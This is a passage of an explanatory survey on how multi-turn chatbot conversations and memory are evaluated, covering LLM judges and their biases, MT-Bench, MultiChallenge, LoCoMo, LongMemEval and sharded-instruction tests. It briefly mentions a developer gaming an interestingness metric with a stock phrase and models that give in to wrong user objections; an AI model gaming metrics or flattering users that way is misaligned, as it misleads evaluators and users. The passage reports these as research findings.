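In the dinner conversation, the obvious follow-up to the almond cake is a reminder about the allergy, but FED's list of follow-ups can't contain it because the list has to work for any conversation. FED also uses only the latest reply as context for most reply-level qualities, although it uses the whole conversation for relevance and correctness. Its scores correlated moderately with human ratings of how interesting a reply was (0.41) and hardly at all with ratings of the chatbot's consistency (0.12). Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the weak consistency result to the training data, because Reddit threads have many participants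 and few of them point out that someone has contradicted an earlier post. They also warn that a developer could game the metric. A chatbot that ended every message with "Isn't that fascinating?" would probably score well on interestingness.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can read the conversation, follow written instructions and explain its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the method popular with MT-Bench, a set of 80 items that each have a question and a follow-up. One item asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The model answers the first question before it receives the second. GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10, and the model's MT-Bench score is the average of its 160 grades.

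In a two-question conversation, the second answer can be understood only alongside the first. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models using a separate prompt for each question, it sometimes picked out the wrong earlier answer. They therefore put both complete conversations in one prompt and told GPT-4 to focus on the second question.

Grading each answer separately takes fewer judgments than comparing answers in pairs. Twenty models need 1,600 grades for each of the two questions, while comparing every pair of models takes 15,200 verdicts per question, and that number grows with the square of the number of models. But pairwise comparison can detect small differences between answers that would both be graded 8. Single grades are also more likely to shift when the evaluator changes the judge model.

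Some replies are hard to grade because the judge gets the answer wrong itself. GPT-4 accepted incorrect answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. The wrong answers in the prompt seem to have misled it. Asking it to work out the solution before grading cut the failures to 6, and giving it a solution it had produced earlier, without seeing the answers, cut them to 3. Reference solutions like these help when a question has a correct answer, but not when it is a matter of taste.

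Most rubrics split the judgement into parts. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use tools such as search, the judge model scores a whole dialogue on five aspects, using a separate call for each. Each aspect gets 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Correctness counts for 30% of the total, consistency, relevance and efficiency for 20% each, and adaptability for 10%. A dialogue that gets 0 for correctness and full marks for everything else therefore still scores 0.70. The benchmark also records separately whether the assistant fully met each of the user's requests.

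A checklist has more specific items. Ye and colleagues wrote 6,317 criteria for the 209 tasks of Hy-MultiTurn, about 30 per task. MultiChallenge, another benchmark of long conversations, also uses criteria written for each conversation. A checklist for the dinner might contain "no nuts" (weight 5), "vegetarian main course" (3), "total within 80 euros" (3) and "quantities for six people" (1). A menu that includes the almond cake but gets everything else right earns 7 points out of 12, or 58%. Hy-MultiTurn therefore also uses a strict score, which counts a response only if it meets every requirement. This menu would score 0, which is the more relevant result for a host with an allergic guest.

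### What sways a judge

The best-known bias concerns position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, then asked judges to compare each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 24%. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The standard correction is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. Randomising the order needs only one run per comparison, and the bias cancels out over many comparisons.

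In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 and called position bias negligible. But he measured it with pairs of identical answers, which doesn't show that the bias has gone, because the judges in the 2023 study also declared a tie whenever two answers were identical and were still unreliable on similar ones. Long inputs can still trigger position bias, at least in small models. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two recorded conversations had been more successful, and two of the judges, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5, chose the first around 90% of the time.

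Swapping the order of the answers lowers accuracy when one answer is clearly better. Soumik tested this on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, because every verdict that flipped became a tie, and a tie is always wrong on that test.

The length of an answer can also bias the verdict. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%. Soumik ran a similar test with answers expanded to nearly three times their original length without any new facts. He subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one, so 0 means no bias. Llama 3.3 scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and GPT-4o −0.04, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly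 favoured the shorter answers, at −0.12. None of the corrections he tried reduced the bias in every model. Evaluators can also adjust the win rates for length afterwards, as AlpacaEval does.

Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose, with scores between 0.40 and 0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10. To check whether the formatted version was simply easier to read, Soumik showed 30 of the pairs to two people. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, but readability alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Stripping the formatting before judging removes the problem, while asking the judge to reason step by step only reduces it, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5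 Pro.

The most effective correction in his study combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the replies. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 71.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 58.0% to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not improve significantly.

Judges may also favour their own style. Reordering the answers is a fairly easy fix for position bias, as *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out, but it doesn't change their style. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's answers had a win rate 10% higher with GPT-4 as judge than with human raters, and Claude-v1's had a win rate 25% higher with Claude-v1 as judge. The judges also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues had too little data to call this a bias.

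In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations, one of them with a deliberate flaw, and ranked 21 judges by how well they found it. GPT-5.5 came second. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Tang, Liu and colleagues call this self-preference. However, the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so favouring its own prose would not help a judge find the flaw. A judge may just find it easier to spot a flaw that matches its own idea of that flaw. Either way, it is sensible to use a judge from a developer that had no part in producing the material, or a panel of judges from several developers.

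### Separating conversation from general ability

A model can do badly on MT-Bench because it loses track of the conversation or because it is bad at maths. TurnWise, a benchmark by Graf and colleagues, tries to separate these causes by setting the same request with and without a conversation before it. GPT-4.1 compares the model's answer after the conversation with a fixed answer from GPT-4, and separately with the model's own answer to the request alone. In the second comparison, a win rate of 50% means that the model answered as well with the conversation as without it.

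| Model | Wins against GPT-4, request alone | Wins against GPT-4, after a conversation | Wins against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 48.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 18.7% | 40.2% |

GPT-5 Chat has the best win rate after a conversation, but its replies still clearly lose to those it gives without the earlier messages. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 have almost the same win rate against GPT-4, but the earlier messages reduce the quality of GPT-5.2's replies less. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, is the only one of the ten that wins more than 50% of comparisons with itself, though it wins only about half its comparisons with GPT-4. The last column therefore measures how well a model maintains its quality after earlier messages, not how good its replies are.

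Llama's row looks contradictory, since the conversation seems to help it in the comparison with GPT-4 and hurt it in the comparison with itself. One possible reason is that Graf and colleagues correct for length in the comparison with GPT-4 but use plain win rates in the self-comparison. If a model writes shorter replies late in a conversation, a judge that favors longer replies would score them lower.

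The training experiments also suggest that the separation is incomplete. Fine-tuning an early version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on 10,000 additional conversations raised its win rate against itself from 30.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning on the same conversations cut to one exchange each raised it to 40.2%, so most of the gain came from more chat training of any kind. The longer conversations helped more against GPT-4, where they raised the win rate from 10.0% to 20.7% and the shortened ones raised it to 16.9%.

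Because the earlier messages are only background, TurnWise tests very little memory. A model that ignored every previous message would win about half its comparisons with itself and finish ahead of nearly all the models that Graf and colleagues tested. The same model would also serve the almond cake. (Laban and colleagues, who spread a single request over several messages, test a situation in which ignoring the earlier ones is fatal.)

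### One evaluator trained on five judges

A panel of judges evens out individual biases, but every conversation then costs several model calls. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, pay for the panel once, during training. Five models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared about 11,000 pairs of conversations on ten qualities and overall. The evaluator, MTDEval, learned from those verdicts. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which stays fixed, turns a conversation into a vector, and a small trainable network turns the vector into a score f. The difference between two scores gives the probability that conversation B is better than A:

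P(B better than A) = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 σ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ, the uncertainty in the scores, is 1. If A scores 1 and B scores 2, the probability that B is better is 76%.

The training also estimates each judge's reliability as two rates: how often the judge picks B when B is better, and how often it picks A when A is better. The program isn't given the correct answers, so it looks for the scores and rates that together make the judges' verdicts most likely. Suppose the scores don't yet favour either conversation, a judge that is right 90% of the time picks B, and one that is right 60% of the time picks A. The probability that B is better is then (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 86%, whereas a majority vote would be a tie.

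MTDEval scores a conversation in 0.10 seconds, about a quarter of the time a chat model of the same size takes as a judge. On pairs of everyday conversations, it chose the one people preferred 81.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% for GPT-4o, ignoring ties. It did much worse than the large models at grading MT-Bench answers one at a time. Training it on judgments from all five judges worked better than training it on those from any one judge.

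The reliability rates can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share. If all five favour replies with bullet points, the program can't distinguish that preference from good judgement, and MTDEval learns the same preference. Tang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that biases can carry over from the judges, so they limited the differences in length between the paired replies.

### Judging whole conversations

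Good replies don't always make a good conversation. For their work on FED, Mehri and Eskenazi had crowd workers rate chats with Meena and chats in which a person played the chatbot's part. Meena's individual replies averaged 4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the person's. But the person's conversations as a whole averaged 4.60, compared with 4.11 for Meena's.

RankJudge tests whether a judge can explain its verdict on a whole conversation. The judge compares two conversations based on the same document, one of which contains a single flaw in one exchange. There are seven kinds of flaw, including contradicting an earlier claim, forgetting an instruction and answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. The judge has to choose the better conversation, name the exchange that went wrong and identify the kind of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three are right. For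 conversations of eight exchanges, a random guess has a 1 in 112 chance of success. The user creates the same difficulty in both conversations, so a judge can't find the flawed one by looking for a tricky question.

Tang, Liu and colleagues rank the judges with the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena also uses, but they treat test items as the opponents, and a judge wins by getting an item right. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first. Weak judges tended to attribute everything to evasion, and the weakest chose that label about 42 percentage points too often. Rewriting the prompt helped little. Claude Opus 4.7 was less accurate with each of four rewritten prompts than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was with the original.

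The researchers checked 120 of the automatically generated pairs by hand and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the hardest items. They then dropped the hardest 5% of all pairs. Since each pair contains only one flaw, the test doesn't measure how well a judge weighs several flaws.

Other evaluators test a judge on their own kind of conversation before relying on it. *SIT-Eval* (2026), which concerns AI tutors, first requires the judge to tell correct from incorrect tutoring in "golden" dialogues with known outcomes. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared six judges with 12 human annotators on 37 conversations and chose GPT-5 mini, which agreed with the annotators as closely as the full GPT-5 did on graded scores and costs less to run.

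This work has to start again with each new judge, and scores from different judges are on different scales. Züfle and colleagues propose a fixed set of 32 anchor conversations, each at least 26 minutes long, whose participants had rated them. A new judge scores the anchors, and a simple formula then shifts and stretches its scores until their average and spread match the human ones:

calibrated score = human mean + (raw score − judge's mean) × (human spread / judge's spread)

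Human ratings of the anchor conversations have a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.094. If a judge's scores for the anchors have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, its 7.5 for another conversation is one standard deviation above its mean, so it becomes 0.785 + 0.094 = 0.879. In a test on 200 flight-booking calls not used for calibration, the method brought the judges' overall scores about five times closer together.

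Calibration doesn't change the order of the scores, so a judge that ranks conversations badly will still rank them badly after calibration. The judges in this study were fairly small open models. On the flight calls, a rule that picked the shorter call identified the agent that had handled the task better more often than any of the judges did.

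## Testing whether a model keeps track of what was said

Context retention is one of the easier qualities to test because it can be checked against facts, such as whether a dessert contains nuts, rather than opinions about whether the dessert is a good idea. A test designer can plant a fact early in a conversation, ask later for something that depends on it, and know in advance which replies are wrong. The difficulty is that "memory" covers several abilities, and a model can have one without another. Each of these invented messages would test a different ability if the user added it to the dinner conversation.

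| Ability | Test message | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | "Which allergy did I mention?" | names nuts |
| Resolving a reference | "Can I make that one the day before?" | takes "that one" to mean the sorbet |
| Obeying an earlier instruction | "Suggest a side dish", when the user asked at the start for a price with every dish | includes the price |
| Replacing an updated fact | "How much do I have left to spend?" | subtracts from 80 euros, not 60 |
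| Not contradicting itself | "The risotto was over budget, wasn't it?" | repeats that the risotto fits |
| Declining when the user never gave the fact | "What time did I say the guests were coming?" | points out that the user gave no time |

### Three scores for the same dinner

Evaluation software often reports the share of replies without a lapse. DeepEval's *Multi-Turn Evaluation Metrics*, the guide to a toolkit for developers, defines it as

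knowledge retention = assistant replies without a lapse / all assistant replies

A language model lists the facts the user has supplied and checks whether the assistant loses track of any in later replies. In the guide's example, a user mentions a peanut allergy, asks for a dessert and gets a suggestion of peanut butter brownies. One of the two replies is a lapse, so the share of replies without a lapse is 0.5, below the pass mark of 0.7 in the example code.

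Six of the eight replies in the dinner conversation have no lapse, a ratio of 0.75, so the conversation passes by the same mark despite the almond cake. Each lapse lowers the ratio less in a longer conversation, and two lapses in twenty replies would give 0.90. The ratio can still help a developer compare two versions of an assistant on similar conversations, but a conversation with a high ratio can still contain a dangerous reply.

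It also requires a judge who can tell which reply went wrong. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in a crisis, had clinicians label conversations reply by reply. Their agreement was close to chance (kappa of about 0.03), compared with a kappa of 0.64 on the final replies of the same conversations. Raters would probably agree more often about memory lapses, because a forgotten allergy is much more clear-cut than poor crisis support.

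The dinner assistant does better on a quiz at the end of the conversation. The evaluator asks it for the guest's allergy, the kind of main course the user wanted and the budget. The user stated all three, and they are still in the model's input, so the assistant could well score 3 out of 3.

A pass-or-fail rule, under which one lapse fails the whole conversation, gives a score of 0. The quiz can give such a different result because each quiz question identifies the fact the model should look for, and a request for a dessert doesn't.

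### Tests within one conversation

In *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) identified four common patterns in collections of real chats and wrote a test for each. Together, the tests contain 168 conversations, with an average of seven exchanges each.

- *Recollection* gives a rule at the start, such as beginning every reply with a word that starts with "c", and checks whether later replies keep to it. In another version, the model has to sort documents using labels that appear only in the first message.
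- *Expansion* asks for several different tasks on the same document.
- *Refinement* adds one more constraint with each message.
- *Follow-up* takes the two-question conversations of MT-Bench and adds three more questions, each about the previous reply.

Simple rules score the recollection tests, and GPT-4 grades everything else from 1 to 10. To separate memory from general ability, Kwan and colleagues also rewrote each request, except the follow-ups, as a single message containing everything the model needed. TurnWise later tried to separate the two in a different way. Llama 2 13B scored higher than Vicuna 13B on the single messages (7.55 to 7.10) but lower in conversation (5.47 to 6.45). GPT-4's score fell less than theirs, from 9.17 to 8.84.

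To find out why scores fell, Kwan and colleagues read 200 replies with the largest drops from five of the better models. In 49.5% the model had ignored an earlier instruction, and in 48% an earlier mistake had misled it. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 already averaged 9.03 in 2024, leaving little room for higher scores.

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests a broad range of abilities with 1,388 conversations. It groups 13 tasks under seven abilities, which in turn fall under three broader ones: understanding the context, adapting to the user's feedback and taking the initiative. The tasks include recalling earlier details, working out what "it" or "these" refers to, and ignoring earlier material after the user changes the subject. GPT-4 wrote more than 1,000 candidate conversations per task, and the benchmark includes only those that all five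 human annotators approved.

Two of the tasks test how a model responds when the user objects to its reply. The objection is right in self-correction and wrong in self-affirmation. Llama 2 7B averaged 8.45 out of 10 on self-correction but 4.97 on self-affirmation. Testing only self-correction would give high scores to a model that always gives in to the user.

The earlier replies in MT-Bench-101 are prewritten, so every model continues from the same good history. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't test how a model continues from its own mistakes, the problem behind nearly half of the failures in MT-Eval. GPT-4 grades each reply, and the lowest grade becomes the grade for the conversation. If six of the dinner replies got 9, the one with the old budget got 5 and the almond cake got 2, the average would be 7.6 but the conversation would score 2. Bai and colleagues argue that using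 the lowest grade matches human intuition, since one bad reply can spoil a conversation whose parts depend on one another. They report 87% agreement between GPT-4's evaluations and those of human experts.

### MultiChallenge and its yes-or-no questions

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) includes a test case in which a user looks for a restaurant for an evening out, mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. The model writes the reply to that last message and passes or fails on that reply alone.

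The benchmark has 273 conversations in four categories. *Inference memory* (113 conversations) tests whether the model uses a detail from earlier in the conversation, such as an allergy, that the last message doesn't mention. *Instruction retention* (69) tests whether it still follows a rule from the first message. *Self-coherence* (50) tests whether it gives in when the user contradicts something it said earlier. In *reliable versioned editing* (41), the user revises a text or a schedule several times and then asks for a change to an earlier version. The overall score is the average of the four category scores, so each editing conversation counts for nearly three times as much as one on inference memory.

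For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final reply alone. In the example, the question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts, so the judge doesn't need to remember the allergy. Judges that used these questions agreed with human raters 94% of the time. When the judges instead received the whole conversation and a description of what counts as failure, they agreed only 37% of the time.

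The six models in that comparison passed only about 23% of the tests on average, so a judge that failed every reply without reading it would have agreed with the humans roughly 77% of the time. Agreement of 94% is still a real improvement on that baseline. At 37% agreement, the judges must have passed many replies that the humans failed, presumably because they, like the models that wrote the replies, missed the detail that mattered.

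The first models tested scored low partly because of how the benchmark was built. Language models drafted conversations designed to make an assistant fail, people edited them, and a conversation was kept only if at least three of six leading models failed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 41.4%. Longer conversations were no harder than shorter ones, at least within the limit of ten turns.

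In 2026 the company behind the benchmark revised 54 of the tasks, mostly to remove ambiguity, and switched to a newer judge. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, report that the judge's agreement with humans rose by more than five points. Gemini 3 Pro then led with 65.7%, just ahead of two versions of GPT-5. On the current leaderboard from Scale Labs, GPT-6.1 Sol has 82.0%, Gemini 4 Argon 78.7% and Muse Spark 75.5%, all above the 66% that Gupta and Siegel raised as a possible soft ceiling. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

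Models have not improved equally across categories. In the March 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro reached 82% on inference memory, while the best score on versioned editing was 57.5% and the average was about 38.5%. Extra reasoning does not always raise scores. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 56.0% without extended reasoning and 37.2% with the maximum amount.

### Memory across separate chats

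In all of these tests, the model has every earlier message in its input. But when someone uses an assistant for months, each new chat, or session, starts without the old ones, and the model can use them only if a program adds them to its input. The simplest program adds all of them, which researchers call the full-context baseline. A memory system instead stores notes or passages from old chats and, when a new message arrives, retrieves the few that look most relevant.

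LoCoMo, by Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), is one of the two main benchmarks for testing whether a model keeps track of what was said. Language models played pairs of acquaintances, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, and human annotators checked and edited the resulting conversations. According to *AMA* (2026), the set in common use has ten conversations, averaging 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The usual test has 1,540 questions, of which 841 need a single passage, 282 need several passages, 321 need reasoning about dates, and 96 need outside knowledge.

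LoCoMo has another 446 "adversarial" questions, which the conversation doesn't answer, according to the counts in *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). Researchers usually leave them out. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) excludes them because most of the systems it compares don't support them. The standard LoCoMo score therefore doesn't test whether a system declines to answer when it should. It also doesn't test whether a system handles updated facts, as *Chronos* (2026) points out.

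Maharana and colleagues scored answers by F1, which, like ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer. The correct answer "She is allergic to tree nuts" therefore gets only 0.5 if the reference is "tree nuts". Most researchers now also use an LLM judge to mark each answer right or wrong.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to how people use an assistant. The researchers wrote 500 questions with the help of a language model, then had two models act out chats containing the answers. The simulated user mentions the relevant facts only in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The researchers then hid these chats among dozens of unrelated ones. The standard version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and a larger one has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. Thirty of the questions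 rest on a false premise, so the model should decline to answer them.

One question asks how many different doctors the user has visited. The answer is three. The evidence is spread across three separate chats, one doctor appears in two of them, and elsewhere the user is only considering a colonoscopy. A system has to find all three chats and count each doctor once.

The 2024 results were poor. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions when it received only the chats that mattered and 60.6% when it received the full history. A later breakdown from supermemory, a company that sells a memory system, shows where GPT-4o had trouble with the full history:

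| Type of question | GPT-4o with the full history |
|---|---|
| Something the assistant said in one chat | 94.6% |
| Something the user said in one chat | 81.4% |
| The latest version of a fact that changed | 78.2% |
| Dates and the order of events | 45.1% |
| Information from several chats | 44.3% |
| A reply that fits the user's known preferences | 20.0% |
| All questions | 60.2% |

Only the last type requires the model to use a fact without naming it, and its score is by far the lowest.

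### High scores and faulty answer keys

In 2026 several developers report more than 90% on both benchmarks. *AI Memory Benchmarks in 2026* (2026), a comparison by Mem0, another vendor, lists a claimed 94.7% on LoCoMo for Zep, although a competitor measured the same system at 75.1%. Another version of the post, *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026), lists a claimed 96.1% for a system called ZeroMemory.

Both claimed scores are higher than a perfect system should get. penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, checked the answer key against the conversations and found 99 mistakes in the 1,540 questions. In one, the correct answer is listed as "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a picture caption describes a red sports car. In another, the date given for "last Saturday" is a Sunday. Twenty-four questions attribute a statement to the wrong person. A system that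 got everything right would score about 93.6%, so a higher score requires a lenient judge, a corrected key or answers that happen to match the key's mistakes.

The judge is lenient. penfieldlabs gave it deliberately wrong answers that were on the right topic but contained none of the right details, and it accepted 63% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. This difference favours a system that finds the right conversation and then answers vaguely.

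Three experts who checked results for *LazyMem* (2026) found wrong answer keys for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions, or 6.1%, close to the 6.4% in the audit. *EvalMem* (2026) scored seven systems again with a second judge, and no score moved by more than 0.6 points. This agreement doesn't show that the judges are accurate, because two overly generous judges would also agree, and these judges scored ordinary answers, not answers written to fool them. *EvalMem* also used newer or larger judge models than the one in the audit. The ranking of systems may well be sound even if the absolute scores are too high.

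LongMemEval has fewer known mistakes, but the leading systems now score too closely for the benchmark to separate them. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) ran his own memory system twice with a Claude Opus model and got 479 and 475 of the 500 questions right. When the same judge marked the first set of answers again, three verdicts changed and the score became 478, which is also the published score of Chronos, one of the leading systems. A different judge gave both runs 472.

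He also rechecked some competitors' results. Mastra's "94.87%" is an average over question types and corresponds to 468 correct answers, or 93.6%. Another project's 481 correct answers came from a version of the benchmark that contains only the chats with the evidence, about two per question instead of 40 to 60. The vendor ContextStream (2026), which reports 484, still describes its result as level with that 481.

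The memory system may also matter less than the model that reads what it retrieves. With the same retrieved material, Chanhnourack's score ranged from 93 to 479 out of 500 depending on the model and its settings. With the same model, his full system scored 474 and a simpler method of selecting chats scored 454, a difference of four percentage points. That gain is probably overstated, because he used all 500 questions while developing the system.

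The most important comparison is with the full-context baseline, whose score depends on the model used. The familiar 60% is from GPT-4o, whose 128,000-token context window barely holds a LongMemEval-S history. Many current models have context windows several times larger, and LoCoMo's conversations are much shorter than LongMemEval-S histories. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared GPT-5 mini, given the whole history, with a system that extracts and retrieves facts, and found that the full history gave better factual recall. A memory system that beats the old 60% may therefore be less accurate than a current model given the whole history, though it can still be cheaper to run.

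### Benchmarks built to be harder

One response has been to make the history too long to fit in the model's context window. BEAM has conversations of up to 10 million tokens, according to a comparison in *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026). LongMemEval-V2's own histories reach 115 million tokens, but they are records of software agents working on websites rather than conversations. Its questions cover what an experienced colleague would know about those sites. The best system answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, and an ordinary coding agent that searched the records as files got 69.3%.

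Conversational benchmarks now test more carefully how systems handle facts that change. *MemTrace* (2026) tests a single fact repeatedly over time, with questions about what is true now, what was true before, and how it changed. A memory that keeps only the latest dinner budget, for example, would fail the question about the earlier one. *MemTrace* also tests how a system behaves when the evidence is missing or contradictory.

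FAMA, a metric from *When Memory Spans Months* by the technology company Genies, checks whether an answer contains the information it should and whether it includes outdated information. If the dinner assistant said that the menu fits the budget of 80 euros and is also under the limit of 60, a check for the number 80 would pass the answer, but FAMA would penalise it for including the outdated limit of 60. Genies tested four language models and six memory systems, and almost all did worse as the history covered a longer period.

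Declining to answer is harder to interpret than the other abilities, because a system that remembers nothing also declines. *CUE-Mem* (2026) found this with questions designed to lead systems to use a memory that didn't apply. The systems did better when the memory came from indirect hints than when the user had stated it, but only because they had often missed the hints and declined to answer. A score for declining therefore means little without a score for recall.

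### Recalling a fact and using it

A system may be able to recall a user's almond allergy and still suggest almonds. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 125 tasks, each pairing a personal fact with two questions. One question asks for the fact directly ("What am I allergic to?"). The other doesn't mention the fact, but the fact should change the answer, as when the user asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. The researchers inserted each fact into a long series of unrelated chats and let 38 more sessions pass before asking the questions.

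| GPT-5 mini with | Direct question | Request that depends on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The best of six memory systems on each test | 100% | 14.4% |
| The worst of the six on each test | 76.0% | 3.2% |
| The fact placed directly in its input | not tested | 84.0% |

The 84% shows that the model can usually identify macarons as containing almonds. The problem is retrieval. A memory system typically looks for stored notes that resemble the new message, and a note about an allergy doesn't resemble a request for a recipe. In the runs with memory systems, the model received the note for at most 12% of these requests. Scores were sometimes a little higher than that, presumably because a cautious reply can mention nuts even when the model hasn't received the note.

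These percentages shouldn't be read as failure rates for everyday use, because Li, Du and colleagues started from 1,000 candidate tasks and discarded 700 in which the fact and the request looked too similar. The remaining tasks lack the similarity that this kind of retrieval relies on. Someone who asks for a nut-free macaron recipe will probably get one. When the researchers kept a short profile of the user in the input for every request, the score rose to 68.8%.

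The allergy was in the dinner assistant's input all along, so retrieval wasn't the problem. The failure is the same kind as in the 16% of cases in which GPT-5 mini had the fact and still didn't apply it. In those tests the fact was right next to the request, while the dinner assistant had five exchanges about risotto and soup in between. Zhu and Yuan's models failed in the same way, since they could restate most of the rules they broke.

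*We Are What We Remember* (2026) measures the same gap in conversations with fictional characters. It subtracts the score for using a fact in dialogue from the score for answering a question about it, and even the memory system with the smallest gap lost 20.1 percentage points. In 36 test cases where all four systems had answered every direct question correctly, the best system still used the facts in dialogue 19.4 points more often than the next best, a difference the direct questions did not reveal. The researchers also examined 100 of the best system's failures and found that the necessary memory had failed to reach the model that writes the replies in only 36 of them.

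## When a request arrives in pieces

If the dinner host had put everything in the first message, from the nut allergy to the shopping list, a good model would probably have produced a safe menu straight away. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which Laban and colleagues first released in 2025, measures how much worse models do when the same request arrives a piece at a time. The final version appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and the project's code page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, lists a best paper award.

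### Cutting an instruction into shards

Laban and colleagues call most earlier multi-turn tests episodic. Each message in such a test sets a small task that refers to previous ones, but a judge can still grade each reply by itself. The researchers wanted conversations in which no single message contains enough information to answer correctly. So they took complete instructions from existing tests, which already have a way to check the answer, and split them into pieces they call "shards".

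In one of the maths problems, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The five shards give the question, the fight with his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting rate. The first shard always states what the user wants overall. A language model proposes how to split each problem, and the researchers check and edit every shard by hand.

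GPT-4o-mini then plays the user. It has all the shards and sends the first one. After each reply, it picks the shard that best fits that reply, rephrases it lightly and sends it, with at most one shard per message. Nothing tells the assistant that more information is coming. Another program sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a hedge or an attempt at an answer, and scores the attempts. The conversation ends when an attempt is right or the shards run out. The assistant receives the score of its best attempt, so it may get five tries with five shards but only one when given the full instruction.

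If the assistant answers after the fourth shard, it will say 3 hours, since 60 / 20 = 3, and that answer is reasonable given the facts so far. After the fifth shard, it has to abandon that solution, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

The model receives the original instruction in one comparison condition and all the shards at once, as a bulleted list, in the other. If cutting up the instruction had lost information or made the wording confusing, scores would fall for the list too.

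Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks with 90 to 120 instructions each, and ran every combination ten times, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. The average score fell from about 90 with the full instruction to about 65 with the shards one at a time. With all the shards at once, the models kept 95.1% of the full score, so lost wording is not the cause. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, are typical:

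| Task | Full instruction | All shards at once | One shard at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The paper also reports an average drop of 39%, which is larger than the 28% loss from 90 to 65 because it averages the percentage losses on each task. Captions and summaries count as much as the other tasks, although models score low on them even when given the full instruction. By this measure, GPT-4.1 lost 38%, and every model lost between about a third and a half. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

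### Average, aptitude and unreliability

A language model that receives the same input twice usually gives two different replies. Ten runs per instruction therefore produce ten scores, S₁ to S₁₀, and Laban and colleagues describe them with three numbers:

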